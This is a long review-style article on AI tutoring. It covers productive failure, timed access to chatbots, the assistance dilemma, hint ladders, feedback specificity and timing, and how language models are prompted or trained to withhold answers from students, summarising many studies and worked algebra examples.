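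Loibl, Tillema and colleagues (2020) found, in *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving*, that teaching first was better for procedures and that merely delaying the teaching did not improve conceptual understanding. If productive failure works, the benefit probably depends on what students do before the explanation and how the teacher uses that work afterwards, so a tutor would need to do more than make students wait.

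### Delaying access to AI

Experiments with AI have mostly tested the effect of making students wait for help. In 2025, Mira Fischer, Holger Rau and Rainer Michael Rilke had 334 university students prepare for an economics exam and paid them based on their results. One group had only a textbook, another could also use a tutor based on GPT-4 from the start, and a third group got the tutor after reading for ten minutes. According to the summary *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average, and students who had it from the start scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait.

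The students with immediate access asked short questions throughout their reading, while those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. The delay therefore seems to have hurt, perhaps because students couldn't get help when they were confused. But the students who waited spent those ten minutes reading an explanation, not attempting a problem, so the result is weak evidence about productive failure.

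Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, came closer to testing the idea. They had 105 university students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answer questions on each. One group could use a chatbot throughout, a second had no access to it, and for the third a program decided when to unlock it. The researchers had trained the program on simulated students, rewarding it for giving access after failed attempts and penalising it for giving access too early. After a drawing activity to take their minds off the texts, all the students answered new questions without AI.

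Students with constant access got 4.0 of 8 questions right, compared with 5.1 for those with timed access and 5.3 for those without AI. Timed access was significantly better than constant access (0.59 SD), but no better than having no AI. The timed group also used the chatbot much less, sending about 2.5 requests per student compared with about 11 in the constant group, and 43% of the timed group never used it. The experimenter had strongly encouraged students to use it in any way they found helpful, including pasting in the questions. The benefit may therefore have come mostly from using the chatbot less, rather than from the timing. The researchers assigned each of the nine sessions to a single condition, so differences between sessions could also have affected the scores.

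Delay helped in one of these experiments and hurt in the other, and students who had to wait for the AI did not outperform both alternatives in either. Another trial, *Hint-Writing With Deferred AI Assistance* (April 2026, listed in Stanford SCALE's research repository), applies the idea to data science students who write hints, a task quite different from a first lesson on a new concept.

There appears to be no trial of a full productive-failure lesson run by an AI tutor. Rotter and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no study had directly investigated productive failure with generative AI, and they did not count their own as an exception. Brcic and Frljic recommend keeping AI out of a student's first attempt at a new idea, except for a gate that unlocks it after the student has tried alone. Research on productive failure gives some support for this when the idea is conceptual and the student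 is old enough, but experiments on AI access don't yet add much support.

A gate would at least stop a student from pasting the strikers problem into a chatbot that gives answers and getting the standard deviation in seconds. But it covers only the first phase of the lesson. In the second, the tutor would have to work with whatever method the student had invented. If she had added up the yearly changes with their signs, it could ask her what she could conclude about Arwen from a score of 0, and then show her how squaring solves the problem. Researchers would need to compare the two lessons on a later unaided test to find out whether this teaches more than a good explanation at the start.

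## How much help to give a student who is stuck

When a student has tried a problem and can't go on, a tutor has to decide how much to tell her. She stays stuck if it tells her too little and has nothing left to work out if it tells her too much. In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring software, named this the *assistance dilemma*.

Some made-up numbers show why the dilemma has no single answer. Suppose a student who solves an equation alone has a 60% chance of remembering the method next week. After a hint the chance is 50%, and after reading the full solution it is 30%. Suppose also that she learns nothing from an equation she fails to solve. Her chance of knowing the method next week is then her chance of reaching the end of the problem times her chance of remembering how she got there:

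| Help | Beginner | Intermediate student | Practised student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% × 60% = 6% | 40% × 60% = 24% | 80% × 60% = 48% |
| A hint | 40% × 50% = 20% | 80% × 50% = 40% | 90% × 50% = 45% |
| Full solution | 100% × 30% = 30% | 100% × 30% = 30% | 100% × 30% = 30% |

The beginner learns most from the full solution, the intermediate student from the hint and the practised student from working alone. The calculation is crude, and research on productive failure suggests that a failed attempt can be useful if teaching follows. But the calculation shows why people who argue for more help and people who argue for less can both find students who support their case. The *Assistance dilemma* page from LearnLab, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the dilemma as a central battleground of the "education wars" over direct instruction and discovery. LearnLab doesn't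 expect either side to win and wants researchers to estimate the best level of help for a given goal and state of knowledge.

### Worked examples

A worked example is about the most help a tutor can give. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* notes that a great many studies have found that worked examples help students, particularly those who know little about the subject, as cognitive load theory predicts.

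A student who already knows the method gains much less from a worked example. She has to read steps she could have produced herself, and she misses the chance to practise recalling them. Help that is good for novices can hold back more advanced students, which psychologists call the *expertise reversal effect*. Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, cite a 2001 paper on it by Slava Kalyuga and colleagues, "When problem solving is superior to studying worked examples". Kalyuga's group found that trade apprentices at first learned more from worked examples, but after further training learned more from solving problems.

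The reversal doesn't appear in every experiment. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* compared four kinds of material, ranging from worked examples through problems with hints to problems with no help. The worked examples required the least time and mental effort. The researchers found no sign that students with more prior knowledge needed different material from students with less.

### More help after failure, less after success

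A human tutor can change the amount of help from minute to minute. VanLehn (2007) describes a 1975 study in which David Wood and David Middleton watched adults teach young children to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

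In *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, Wood and Wood (1999) turned such observations into a rule. When a learner is in trouble, the tutor offers help at once. If she is still in trouble, the tutor becomes more explicit, and after about three cues it gives the answer or demonstrates the next step. Whenever she succeeds, the tutor helps less. They called this *contingent tutoring* because the help depends on what the learner has just done.

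They built the rule into QUADRATIC, a program that taught 14- and 15-year-olds to expand expressions such as (x + n)². It had five levels of help, from general feedback to a demonstration of the next step. A pupil who succeeded after a level 3 hint would get level 2 the next time she asked, and one who asked again straight away would get level 4. The program couldn't detect whether a silent pupil was thinking or lost, so it waited for her to ask for help.

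A tutor that waits for requests will probably miss some of the students who need help most. Wood and Wood divided their 42 pupils by their scores on an algebra test. The weaker pupils made twice as many errors as the stronger ones and corrected fewer of them alone, yet they asked for help after only 11% of their errors, compared with 27% for the stronger pupils. When they did get help, it worked about as often as it did for the stronger pupils. Among the weaker pupils, those who tended to ask for help instead of risking an error did better on later paper tests, but with only 20 pupils in that group, this correlation is weak evidence that asking for help caused the learning.

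### How students get around a hint ladder

Many older tutoring programs offered help as a *hint ladder*, in which each request brings a more explicit hint. Suppose a student must find the third angle of a triangle whose other angles are 50° and 60°. The first hint might prompt her to think about what she knows about the angles of a triangle. The second might remind her that they add up to 180°. The final hint tells her to subtract 50 and 60 from 180 and enter 70.

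A student can skip the first two hints, click through to the last one and copy the answer, 70. This is called *hint abuse*. The opposite is *help avoidance*, in which a student keeps guessing when a hint would help her. In *The Help Tutor*, Roll, Aleven and McLaren report that students often ask for help too frequently or not frequently enough, and they built a second tutor to teach good help-seeking. In an earlier analysis, Aleven and colleagues classified 72% of students' actions in a geometry tutor as one or the other of these unproductive uses of help.

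That figure depends on the researchers' idea of good help-seeking, and students can make the same clicks for different reasons. A pupil whom Wood and Wood call Hazel asked QUADRATIC for help continually, even on the simplest tasks, though she made only one slip. A stricter program might have refused her, but she later asked for less help and had one of the largest gains in the study. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) used timing data to look for students who make good use of a final hint. Their measure correlated strongly with learning gains, and they think it captures students explaining the step to themselves. For those students, the final hint works like a small worked example.

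Another pupil, Max, made 13 wrong moves in a row and was among those who learned least. On a larger scale, this is *wheel-spinning*, or practising a skill for a long time without mastering it. *Avoiding Help Avoidance* (2020) describes how Joseph Beck and Yue Gong found it in two mathematics programs. They treated each student's work on each skill as one case, and counted it as wheel-spinning if the student had practised the skill ten times without mastering it. This was true of 31% of cases in one program and 38% in the other. Students who hadn't mastered a skill by the tenth attempt seldom did so later. A program with a mastery rule, which requires a set number of correct answers before a student moves on, can keep such a student on the same skill indefinitely.

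Students treat AI tutors in much the same way. *TutorTrace* (2026) cites a course in which Kapoor and colleagues gave 885 students a programming assistant with a "See Solution" control that switched off its restrictions. Half of the students used it on at least one of three problems, and 14% used it on all three. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) found that students who used chatbots more, particularly to get answers, tended to score lower on an exam. A teaching intervention reduced the habit but didn't significantly improve average grades.

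### What happened when a chemistry tutor's questions failed

A designer can prevent hint abuse by telling the language model never to give the answer, or can train a model to judge how much to say, as Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) do in *The Assistance Dilemma*. The first approach leaves open what the tutor should do when its questions don't help. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) examined the consequences in 1,260 sessions from a general chemistry course at an American university. Students used a guided tutor based on GPT-4o to plan solutions to eight assigned problems. Its instructions were never to solve the problem, to ask one question at a time and to give increasingly specific hints after wrong answers. They also included four scripted questions with the correct answers.

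An *impasse* is a point where a student cannot work out a correct next step from what she knows. The researchers counted a message as an impasse turn if the student gave a wrong or vague answer, hedged with words such as "maybe", or asked for help. Of the students' 20,462 messages, 6,630 were impasse turns. They counted a student as recovered if her next message was completely correct.

Students recovered after 39.7% of first impasse turns, 32.6% of second turns and 26.2% of third turns. From the sixth turn on, the rate was 18.8%. After adjusting for the kind of impasse, the stage of the problem and the tutor's replies, Ahtisham and colleagues estimated that each further turn cut the odds of recovery by 12.7%, which would lower a 40% chance of recovery to about 37%.

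The replies that went with recovery changed as the impasse wore on. This table compares the predicted recovery rate when the tutor's reply contained a given move with the rate when it didn't:

| Move in the tutor's reply | First impasse turn | Fourth impasse turn |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted question | 20 points higher | 3 points higher |
| Follow-up question | 15 points higher | 3 points higher |
| Addressing the student's error | 5 points higher | 12 points higher |

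Students recovered in 55.5% of cases after the tutor asked a scripted question at the start of an impasse. When that failed and the tutor next asked another scripted question, students recovered in 28.1% of 299 cases, compared with 39.8% of 88 cases when the tutor addressed the error instead. The gap of about 12 points is uncertain. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 23 points, and it would be wider if it accounted for several impasses coming from the same session.

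A fifth of the sessions ended early, before the student had sent ten messages or reached the calculations. In these sessions, even after the conversation had moved on to strategy, 60% of the next turns went back to which concepts were relevant, compared with 18% in sessions that reached the calculations. When students couldn't name the concept, the tutor seems to have kept asking the same kind of question until they left.

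These results come from logs of ordinary use, where the tutor's replies depended on what the student had written rather than on random assignment. The tutor can address an error only if the student has given an answer, and a student who gives one may be closer to recovering than one who writes "idk". The researchers adjusted for the kind of impasse, but not for everything else in the message that could have affected the tutor's reply.

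The falling recovery rate has a similar problem. Suppose half of all students have a 60% chance of recovering at every turn, however long they have been stuck, and the other half have a 20% chance. Overall, 40% would recover after the first turn, 33% of those still stuck after the second, and 28% after the third. This is close to the real pattern, but here the rate falls only because the students who recover more easily leave the group first. Recovery also measures performance rather than learning. A student who repeats what the tutor has just explained counts as recovered, and students took no later unaided test to show what they had learned.

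### One instruction or many

Ahtisham and colleagues also took 150 of the impasses and compared three replies to each. One came from a model told only to respond as a tutor, and the second from the same model told also to guide the student instead of giving the answer. The third was the reply that the chemistry tutor had actually sent under its detailed instructions. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained each move, and the number of different combinations of moves:

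| | Told only to tutor | Also told not to give the answer | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 50.7% | 0% | 19.3% |
| Hint or partial answer | 43.3% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Follow-up question | 62.7% | 100% | 35.3% |
| Addressing the error | 37.3% | 33.3% | 16.0% |
| Combinations of moves | 14 | 3 | 51 |

When the only added instruction was not to give the answer, the model stopped giving hints as well as answers and asked a question every time. In one impasse, a student working on a sample of cobalt made up of two isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) guessed that the sample's average atomic mass was greater than the mass of either isotope. The model told only to tutor wrote out the equations for the whole solution. The model told not to give the answer asked the student how to express the fraction of each isotope, without explaining what was wrong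 with the guess. The chemistry tutor explained that the average must lie between the two masses, then asked how to use this to find the percentages.

The detailed instructions produced more varied replies, but not necessarily better teaching. The chemistry tutor addressed the error in only 38% of the impasses that involved a conceptual error, while the model told only to tutor did so in all of them. The instructions were not the only difference, because the chemistry tutor ran on GPT-4o and the other replies came from the newer GPT 5.6. Only the difference between the first two columns isolates the effect of an instruction.

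### The same student under two rules

The algebra student from the first example turned 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 into 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 and got x = 9. This time, suppose she never properly learned what a number in front of a bracket does. The table shows five turns of an invented conversation, first under the rule "never give the answer" and then under a rule that adds help after each failure.

| Where she is | Never give the answer | More help after each failure |
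|---|---|---|
| 1. She knows that 9 is wrong but not why | Asks what the 3 multiplies | Asks what the 3 multiplies |
| 2. She thinks it multiplies only the x | Asks whether it multiplies anything else | Points out that she left the 4 unchanged, and asks what the 3 does to it |
| 3. She tries 3x − 7 | Asks where the 7 came from | Shows that 2(y + 5) is y + 5 + y + 5, or 2y + 10, and asks her to treat 3(x − 4) the same way |
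| 4. She is lost | Asks what she remembers about brackets | Gives the step, 3(x − 4) = 3x − 12, and asks her to finish |
| 5. The two conversations have now diverged | She demands the answer, and the tutor asks her to look at the bracket again | She gets 17, and the tutor sets 4(x − 3) = 3x + 2 |

Both tutors start with the same question. If the student had only made a careless mistake, she would probably have corrected it at that point, and the choice of rule would have made no difference. Once her replies show that she doesn't know how brackets work, a tutor following the first rule keeps asking her for knowledge she doesn't have.

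The second rule has its own drawback. By the fourth turn the tutor has done the step the exercise was meant to practise, so the new equation matters more than the 17. The student has to expand the bracket herself in the new equation, and if she gets 14, she has done it at least once without being given the step. A student who notices the pattern could also send three careless answers to get the fourth reply. Designers can discourage this by requiring a real attempt each time, though the tutor then has to judge what counts as one.

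*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule much like the second one. In the study, 131 adults wrote three short Python programs, each with a different AI tutor, and the order of the tutors varied. One tutor gave answers and code on request, and another only asked questions. The third gave increasing levels of help with each decision in the program, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. It first named the decision, then added a specific hint, then worked through a smaller problem of the same kind. If none of these helped, it made that one decision for the student and moved on. After any success it returned to the first level, whereas QUADRATIC came down one level at a time.

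Participants reported putting as much effort into working out their approach with the ladder as with the question-only tutor, and more than with the answering tutor. Their frustration averaged 2.0 on a five-point scale with the answering tutor, 2.4 with the ladder and 2.7 with the question-only tutor. The ladder and question-only tutors both had a safety rule that made them stop holding back in some cases, such as when a participant said they were giving up. This rule led the tutor to give the full answer in 16.0% of question-only sessions and 6.1% of ladder sessions.

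The ladder tutor would write code once a participant had settled the decisions, and it put complete programs in the chat about as often as the answering tutor did. Its participants had to decide more before getting code, but it is unknown whether they learned more from doing so, because there was no later test and the analysis covered only people who had finished all three tasks.

The experiment also showed that reducing help after success is difficult in practice because students often don't answer the tutor's question. Hou and colleagues examined 515 occasions when the ladder tutor had reduced its help, and only 282 followed an answer. In most of the others, the participant had pasted in a plan or program without comment. A short reply about the right decision was a better sign than a long one about something else. When participants had written about a different decision, the tutor later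 had to make 65% of the open decisions for them, roughly twice the usual rate, although this figure is based on only 20 decisions. If the algebra student answers a question about the bracket with a careful paragraph on moving the 2x to the other side, the tutor should still treat the bracket as unsolved.

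## How specific feedback should be and when it should come

A hint helps a student who hasn't found the next step, while feedback responds to an answer she has given. The tutor has to decide how soon to give feedback and how much to tell her about the error and its correction. Researchers call this level of detail *feedback specificity*.

### Five replies to one wrong answer

The algebra student has turned 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 into 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 and answered 9. In a review of more than 100 publications, Shute (2008), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, arranged a dozen kinds of feedback roughly from the simplest to the most complex. Five levels are enough to show how the student's remaining work changes:

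| Level | Message | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 9 is not correct. | Find the error, understand it and solve the equation again |
| Correct answer | x is 17. | Work out how to get 17, or just copy it |
| Location of the error | Look again at the line where you removed the bracket. | See what is wrong with that line, then solve the equation again |
| Reason for the error | The 3 multiplies the 4 as well as the x. | Rewrite the line and solve the equation |
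| Full correction | 3(x − 4) is 3x − 12, so 3x − 12 = 2x + 5 and x = 17. | Read the solution and understand it |

A message can give more information about the answer without giving more about the error. "x is 17" gives the result but nothing about the bracket. And a student who knows how to check her work can learn a lot from "9 is not correct". If she puts 9 into her second line, both sides come to 23, but in the original equation the left side is 15 and the right side is 23. She must have gone wrong between the original equation and her second line, and she would have learned the same thing from the message about location.

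With vague feedback, a student who doesn't think to check her work, or who never learned the rule, finds out only that she has failed. Shute notes that such feedback can frustrate students and leave them unsure how to respond. But many students ignore feedback that is too long or complicated, so a full correction may not help either.

### Average effects, and how much they vary

Feedback has a strong reputation in education, partly because a 2007 review by John Hattie and Helen Timperley averaged the results of earlier meta-analyses and put its effect at 0.79 SD. Hattie later helped revise that figure in *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), which went back to the original experiments and combined 994 effects from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. The average was 0.55 SD, and removing 35 extreme results lowered it to 0.48. A few of those results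 came from a review of music as a reward for students, which reported effects of more than 10 SD. Studies with a control group averaged 0.42 SD. Half of the effects date from 1985 or earlier, long before AI tutors.

The spread of effects matters as much as the average. Of the effects that Wisniewski and colleagues collected, 17% were negative. Kluger and DeNisi's older meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), also covered research outside education. It combined 607 effects and found an average improvement of 0.41 SD, but more than a third of the interventions made performance worse. Neither chance nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this. Shute lists kinds of feedback that tend to impede learning, including messages that seem critical or controlling, grades that rank a student against her classmates, and interruptions while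 she is solving a problem.

More recently, in *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*, Brummer, de Boer and colleagues found an average effect of 0.41 SD for 116 interventions that delivered feedback digitally. The timing of the test seems to matter. In an earlier meta-analysis of computer-based teaching that Shute describes, Roger Azevedo and Robert Bernard found an average effect of 0.80 SD on immediate tests but only 0.35 SD on delayed ones. The immediate and delayed averages come from different sets of studies, so they don't measure how quickly the benefit fades, but they are a reason to distrust a score from the end of the lesson.

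Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that feedback works better the more information it contains. The average effect was 0.24 SD for rewards and punishments, 0.46 for feedback that marked and corrected answers, and 0.99 for what they call high-information feedback. Besides correcting answers, high-information feedback helped students monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation. Its average came from only 42 effects, and the studies behind the three averages also differed in their tasks and students.

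Experiments that directly compared kinds of feedback have had mixed results. A 2015 meta-analysis of 40 studies of computer-based learning, by Fabienne van der Kleij and colleagues, found that explanations helped considerably more than right-or-wrong marks or correct answers alone. But Shute describes a 1985 experiment in which undergraduates answered 16 questions about a long text. Those who saw only the correct answers did better, and used their time more efficiently, than those who also got explanations of their errors.

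In 1989 Derek Sleeman and colleagues reported three algebra studies in which human tutors either explained a student's particular error or just retaught the correct procedure. Both methods beat no tutoring, but explaining the error worked no better than reteaching. These studies suggest that a language model's ability to discuss why a student took a particular step may add less than expected when the goal is to carry out a procedure. A short explanation of the bracket rule might help the algebra student as much as an analysis of her mistake.

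### Fewer errors to learn from

Specific feedback can also help a student through practice without preparing her to work alone. In an experiment that Shute describes, Gary Phye and Cheryl Sanders gave students working on word analogies either general advice or the correct answers. Those who got the answers did better on a retention test but no better on new problems.

In *Feedback specificity, exploration, and learning* (Goodman, Wood and Hendrickx, 2004), people who received more specific feedback performed better while practising, but they explored less, and their advantage did not last or carry over to a modified task. Goodman and colleagues suggest that people who received different levels of detail may have learned in different but equally beneficial ways, and they do not conclude that specific feedback reduced learning overall.

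In a second experiment, reported in *Feedback specificity, learning opportunities, and learning* (2004), Goodman and Wood found that more specific feedback helped people learn how to respond when things were going well but made it harder to learn how to respond when things were going badly. A later paper, *Feedback specificity, information processing, and transfer of training* (2011), found that trainees given less specific feedback encountered more of the challenging parts of the task and relied more on deliberate reasoning.

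The most likely explanation is that specific feedback helps people avoid errors, so they get less practice in dealing with them. If a tutor corrects the algebra student's bracket as soon as she writes it, she never gets an answer that fails when she puts it back into the original equation, and never has to find the mistake that caused the failure. On a test, where nobody corrects the bracket, she may hand in 9 without noticing anything wrong. But these experiments trained people for work rather than school mathematics. Making more errors also helps only if the student can learn from them, and one who has never understood brackets may just repeat the same mistake.

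### The guidance hypothesis

Researchers had already found a similar pattern in how people learn physical movements. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) noted that telling people about their errors more often improves their performance during training but can make them do worse on later tests of retention or transfer. According to the *guidance hypothesis*, frequent feedback guides the learner to the right movement, but she comes to depend on it and doesn't learn to detect errors herself.

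In a 1989 experiment by Richard Schmidt and colleagues, which Shute describes, people practised a simple task that required precise timing. They learned how they had done either after every attempt or only after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. The longer they waited for feedback, the worse they did during practice, but the fewer errors they made on a delayed test.

*The extent and arrangement of assistance during training impacts test performance* reports another experiment, which varied how much help people received with a new way of moving a computer mouse. People with constant assistance did better in training than people with none, but scored worst of all when tested without assistance. People whose assistance had gradually faded scored best. This supports giving help and then gradually withdrawing it, rather than giving none from the start.

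Practising a movement is only loosely comparable to learning algebra. Someone practising a movement can feel roughly what she did and, with experience, can judge it without being told. An algebra student can check her answer by substituting it into the equation, but only if somebody has taught her to. The guidance hypothesis is therefore a good reason for a tutor to mark fewer steps as the student improves, but not to leave a beginner without an explanation.

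### Immediate or delayed

Researchers have compared immediate and delayed feedback for decades, with mixed results. Supporters of immediate feedback argue that it stops errors from becoming fixed in memory, while supporters of delay argue that a student who has had time to forget her wrong answer will learn the right one without interference. Researchers also use "delay" for anything from a few seconds to several weeks, which makes their results hard to combine.

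For procedures, immediate feedback at least saves time. Albert Corbett and John Anderson tested four versions of a programming tutor:

- The tutor stepped in at every error and made the student correct it before going on.
- It flagged errors at once, but the student decided when to fix them.
- It checked the work only when the student asked.
- It gave no help with the steps.

According to Shute, students who had to immediately correct each error finished the problems fastest and did as well on the tests as students given the other two kinds of feedback.

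Marvin Schroth had people work out a concept from examples, and waited 0, 10, 20 or 30 seconds before telling them whether they were right. Delay slowed their initial learning but improved transfer a week later. Comparing this with another experiment, Shute tentatively concludes that immediate feedback is more efficient for procedures such as programming and mathematics, and that delay may be better for transfer of concepts. Other studies in Shute's review suggest that immediate feedback suits hard tasks and weaker students, while delayed feedback suits easy tasks and stronger students.

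Shute also points out that many studies in real courses favour immediate feedback, while many laboratory studies favour delay. A possible reason is that immediate feedback has opposing effects, and which is larger depends on the situation. It motivates students to practise and shows them which action caused which result, but it also encourages them to be careless and rely on information they won't have later.

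In 2002, Santosh Mathan and Kenneth Koedinger reviewed studies of feedback timing and concluded that the best timing depends on the task and on what the learner can do. In 2005 they described a tutor that lets students find and repair their own errors. Such a tutor could stay silent in the bracket problem while the student writes 3x − 4 and reaches 9, then ask her to put 9 into the original equation. If she gets 15 on one side and 23 on the other but can't trace the difference to the bracket, the tutor can explain. The delay then depends on how far she gets by herself, and she doesn't need the explanation if she spots her error.

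### When a language model writes the feedback

Language models can write a specific comment on an essay or a solution in seconds, and in most trials students use such comments to improve their work. But students who revise with the comments in front of them still have help, so a better revision shows performance rather than learning.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarizes several randomized trials. In one, 459 upper secondary students wrote argumentative essays in English as a foreign language. Those who got feedback from GPT-3.5 before revising produced revisions 0.19 SD better than those who were only told to revise. In another trial, almost all the benefits disappeared once students no longer had the feedback.

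It is also unclear whether AI feedback works better than human feedback. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found an average difference of 0.25 SD in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60. That range includes both a small disadvantage and a large advantage for AI, so the result doesn't establish that the two are equally good.

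#### Better essays, similar test scores

The clearest example of revision and learning not improving together is a trial in an introductory economics course. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) had teaching assistants comment on the essays of 354 students. For half of the students, the assistants saw suggestions from a language model, which they could use, edit or ignore. For the other half, they had no suggestions from the model but had the same marking criteria and a stock of earlier comments. The two groups of students swapped conditions for the second essay.

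The AI suggestions made feedback more specific and longer, averaging 286 words per essay compared with 157 without them. Comments written with the suggestions were also more likely to guide students without giving the answer. When a student had considered only how a tax affects consumers, for example, one suggestion was to ask who bears the tax burden. An automated check rated 97.6% of the points made with AI suggestions as accurate, compared with 96.0% of those made without them.

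Students who got the AI-assisted comments wrote better final drafts, by about 5 percentage points (0.50 SD). This estimate should be treated with caution because the software that scored the drafts used the same method as the software that suggested the comments. The scoring software's judgements matched a human expert's in 84.6% of 2,100 cases. Students also took a test after the revision, which people graded without knowing which comments each student had received. The average was 59% for students who got AI-assisted comments and 56% for the others, a difference that was not significant.

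The main analysis of the test compared students whose final drafts were equally good, so it left out anything they learned by writing a better draft. That learning should count, but it was probably tiny. In the same analysis, a draft 5 points better went with a test score less than half a point higher. Lu and colleagues suggest that students had too little practice, since each criterion usually gave them only one chance to apply an idea. A good comment may help a student fix one paragraph without giving them enough practice to use the idea elsewhere.

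Teaching assistants checked every one of these comments, so those from an unsupervised tutor may not be as accurate. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 30% of ChatGPT's algebra hints were rejected for low quality. That rate is weak evidence about current models, but errors matter more as feedback becomes more specific. A tutor that names the wrong cause of a student's error can lead her to change a line that was right, while one that only asks her to look at her work again is unlikely to mislead her.

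#### Feedback that students can decline

*LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) tested 885 college students training to be tutors on a new task without AI feedback. In one lesson, they had to respond to a pupil's mistake, and one wrote, "Aaron, I see you made a mistake in the first step." GPT-3.5 advised against mentioning the mistake so directly and offered a rewritten version that invited the pupil to look at the step together. Giving learners a rewritten response is close to a full correction, though they could then try again.

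Learners who received this feedback scored 0.10 SD higher on the test than those who did not. But they had chosen to request it, and may already have been more motivated or able. Being offered the feedback had no significant effect. When Thomas and colleagues adjusted for how likely each learner was to request it, they found significant benefits of 0.28 and 0.33 SD in two of the seven lessons. All learners also received non-AI feedback later in the lesson, so the trial measured what the AI feedback added.

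#### A hint first or the answer at once

Few of these trials varied how much the AI revealed. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did so in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, a trial with 199 American college students recruited online. The students answered 13 questions about the use of words and pictures in teaching, and GPT-5 wrote the feedback. After each answer, one group got the correct answer with an explanation. The other group first got encouragement and a hint, and saw the answer and explanation only if they continued to struggle.

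Students who got the explanation at once scored higher on the final test than those who got hints first, averaging 11.2 points out of 20 compared with 10.4 after adjusting for starting scores, a difference of roughly 0.3 SD. The groups spent about the same time practising. Students who got hints first felt more encouraged but reported more mental effort, and the extra effort was not associated with higher scores.

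This is a reason not to assume that a tutor teaches more by making students work harder. Every student had to try each question before seeing any feedback, and guessing again after that may have taken time away from studying the explanation. Students who made three or more attempts on many questions scored lower on the test, and Cao and colleagues suspect that some were rushing through the hints to reach the answer. But students who found the material harder would also have needed more attempts, so rushing may not have caused the low scores.

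The final test came immediately after practice and used the same questions as the initial test. Without a delayed test, nobody knows whether the students who got hints first would have caught up. A delay can change the result, since recalling a passage beat rereading it only on a later test.

Cao and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, two changes to the hints. The tutor could make students wait before a second attempt, or have them respond to a question in the feedback before they resubmit. The algebra student might then have to explain what the 3 does to the 4 before entering another value for x.

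## How language models are made to hold back answers

A tutor can give hints in stages, or wait for a student to find her own error, only if the language model behind it doesn't state the answer first, and a general-purpose model usually does. If the algebra student pastes 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 into an ordinary chatbot, she will probably get every step down to x = 17, even if she only wanted a hint. This behaviour comes from how companies train their models. Designers can counter it with written instructions, with further training on examples of teaching, or by rewarding the model when a simulated student does well after a conversation.

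### Why a model answers by default

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Macina and colleagues note that much of this text consists of questions followed directly by answers, so the model learns to answer questions right away. Records of real tutoring, where the answer might come ten turns later, are scarce. In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) attribute the shortage to privacy protections, practical obstacles and doubts about data quality.

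In the next stage, *preference training*, people write or compare replies, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they favour. According to Perczel and colleagues, companies have instructed these people to aim for complete answers in as few turns as possible. That suits someone who wants a recipe or a line of code. But a tutor's question such as "What does the 3 multiply?" doesn't give a complete answer and adds a turn. Its value shows only in what the student writes later, so a rater who sees one reply at a time can't give it credit for that. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that the team behind ChatGPT admits students can use the standard version as an "answer machine".

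### What a tutoring prompt contains

Instructing a model to hold back answers is the easiest method, because it requires no retraining. Northeastern University's *Claude Learning Mode Prompt Sample* (2025) reproduces the instructions given to Anthropic's model Claude in a study project for a calculus course. Claude was to use leading questions, nudge a student who was heading the wrong way, and not solve homework problems directly. If the student struggled, Claude was to break the idea into simpler parts, find an analogy or try another explanation. But if the student asked for flashcards, an outline or a study guide, Claude was to make them without asking further questions.

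These instructions leave the hardest decisions to the model because they call for a balance between questioning and direct instruction without specifying when to switch. The rules can also conflict. If the algebra student asked for a study guide with 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 as its worked example, Claude could follow the rule about study materials and break the one about homework.

Macina and colleagues' prompt for their own tutor sets out the order of events more exactly. The tutor may not state the final answer before the student reaches it, or name the method before she makes an attempt. A guess, a written step or a description of a dead end counts as an attempt, but "how do I do this?" does not. If she has genuinely tried and can't produce any of these, the tutor may demonstrate the idea on a different example and have her apply it. This gives a beginner who has never understood brackets a way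 forward, which a bare rule never to give the answer would not.

### How well instructions work

In early 2024, a team at Polygence, which offers online tutoring by human experts, built an AI tutor for student projects by prompting GPT-4. Perczel and colleagues, two of whom work there, report that the team spent months adding rules for each new situation, but the model still couldn't reliably vary where it placed its questions or avoid long blocks of text. By early 2025, after trying several newer models, the team had concluded that prompting was not enough. The company then trained a model on its own tutoring records, so it had an interest in that conclusion.

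Measurements from the same period point the same way. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had models tutor a simulated student through 500 mathematics problems. GPT-4o gave away the solution in 35% of conversations even though its prompt told it to behave like a tutor. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 7-billion-parameter version did so in 29% and the 72-billion one in 61%, so a more capable model could be worse at withholding. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

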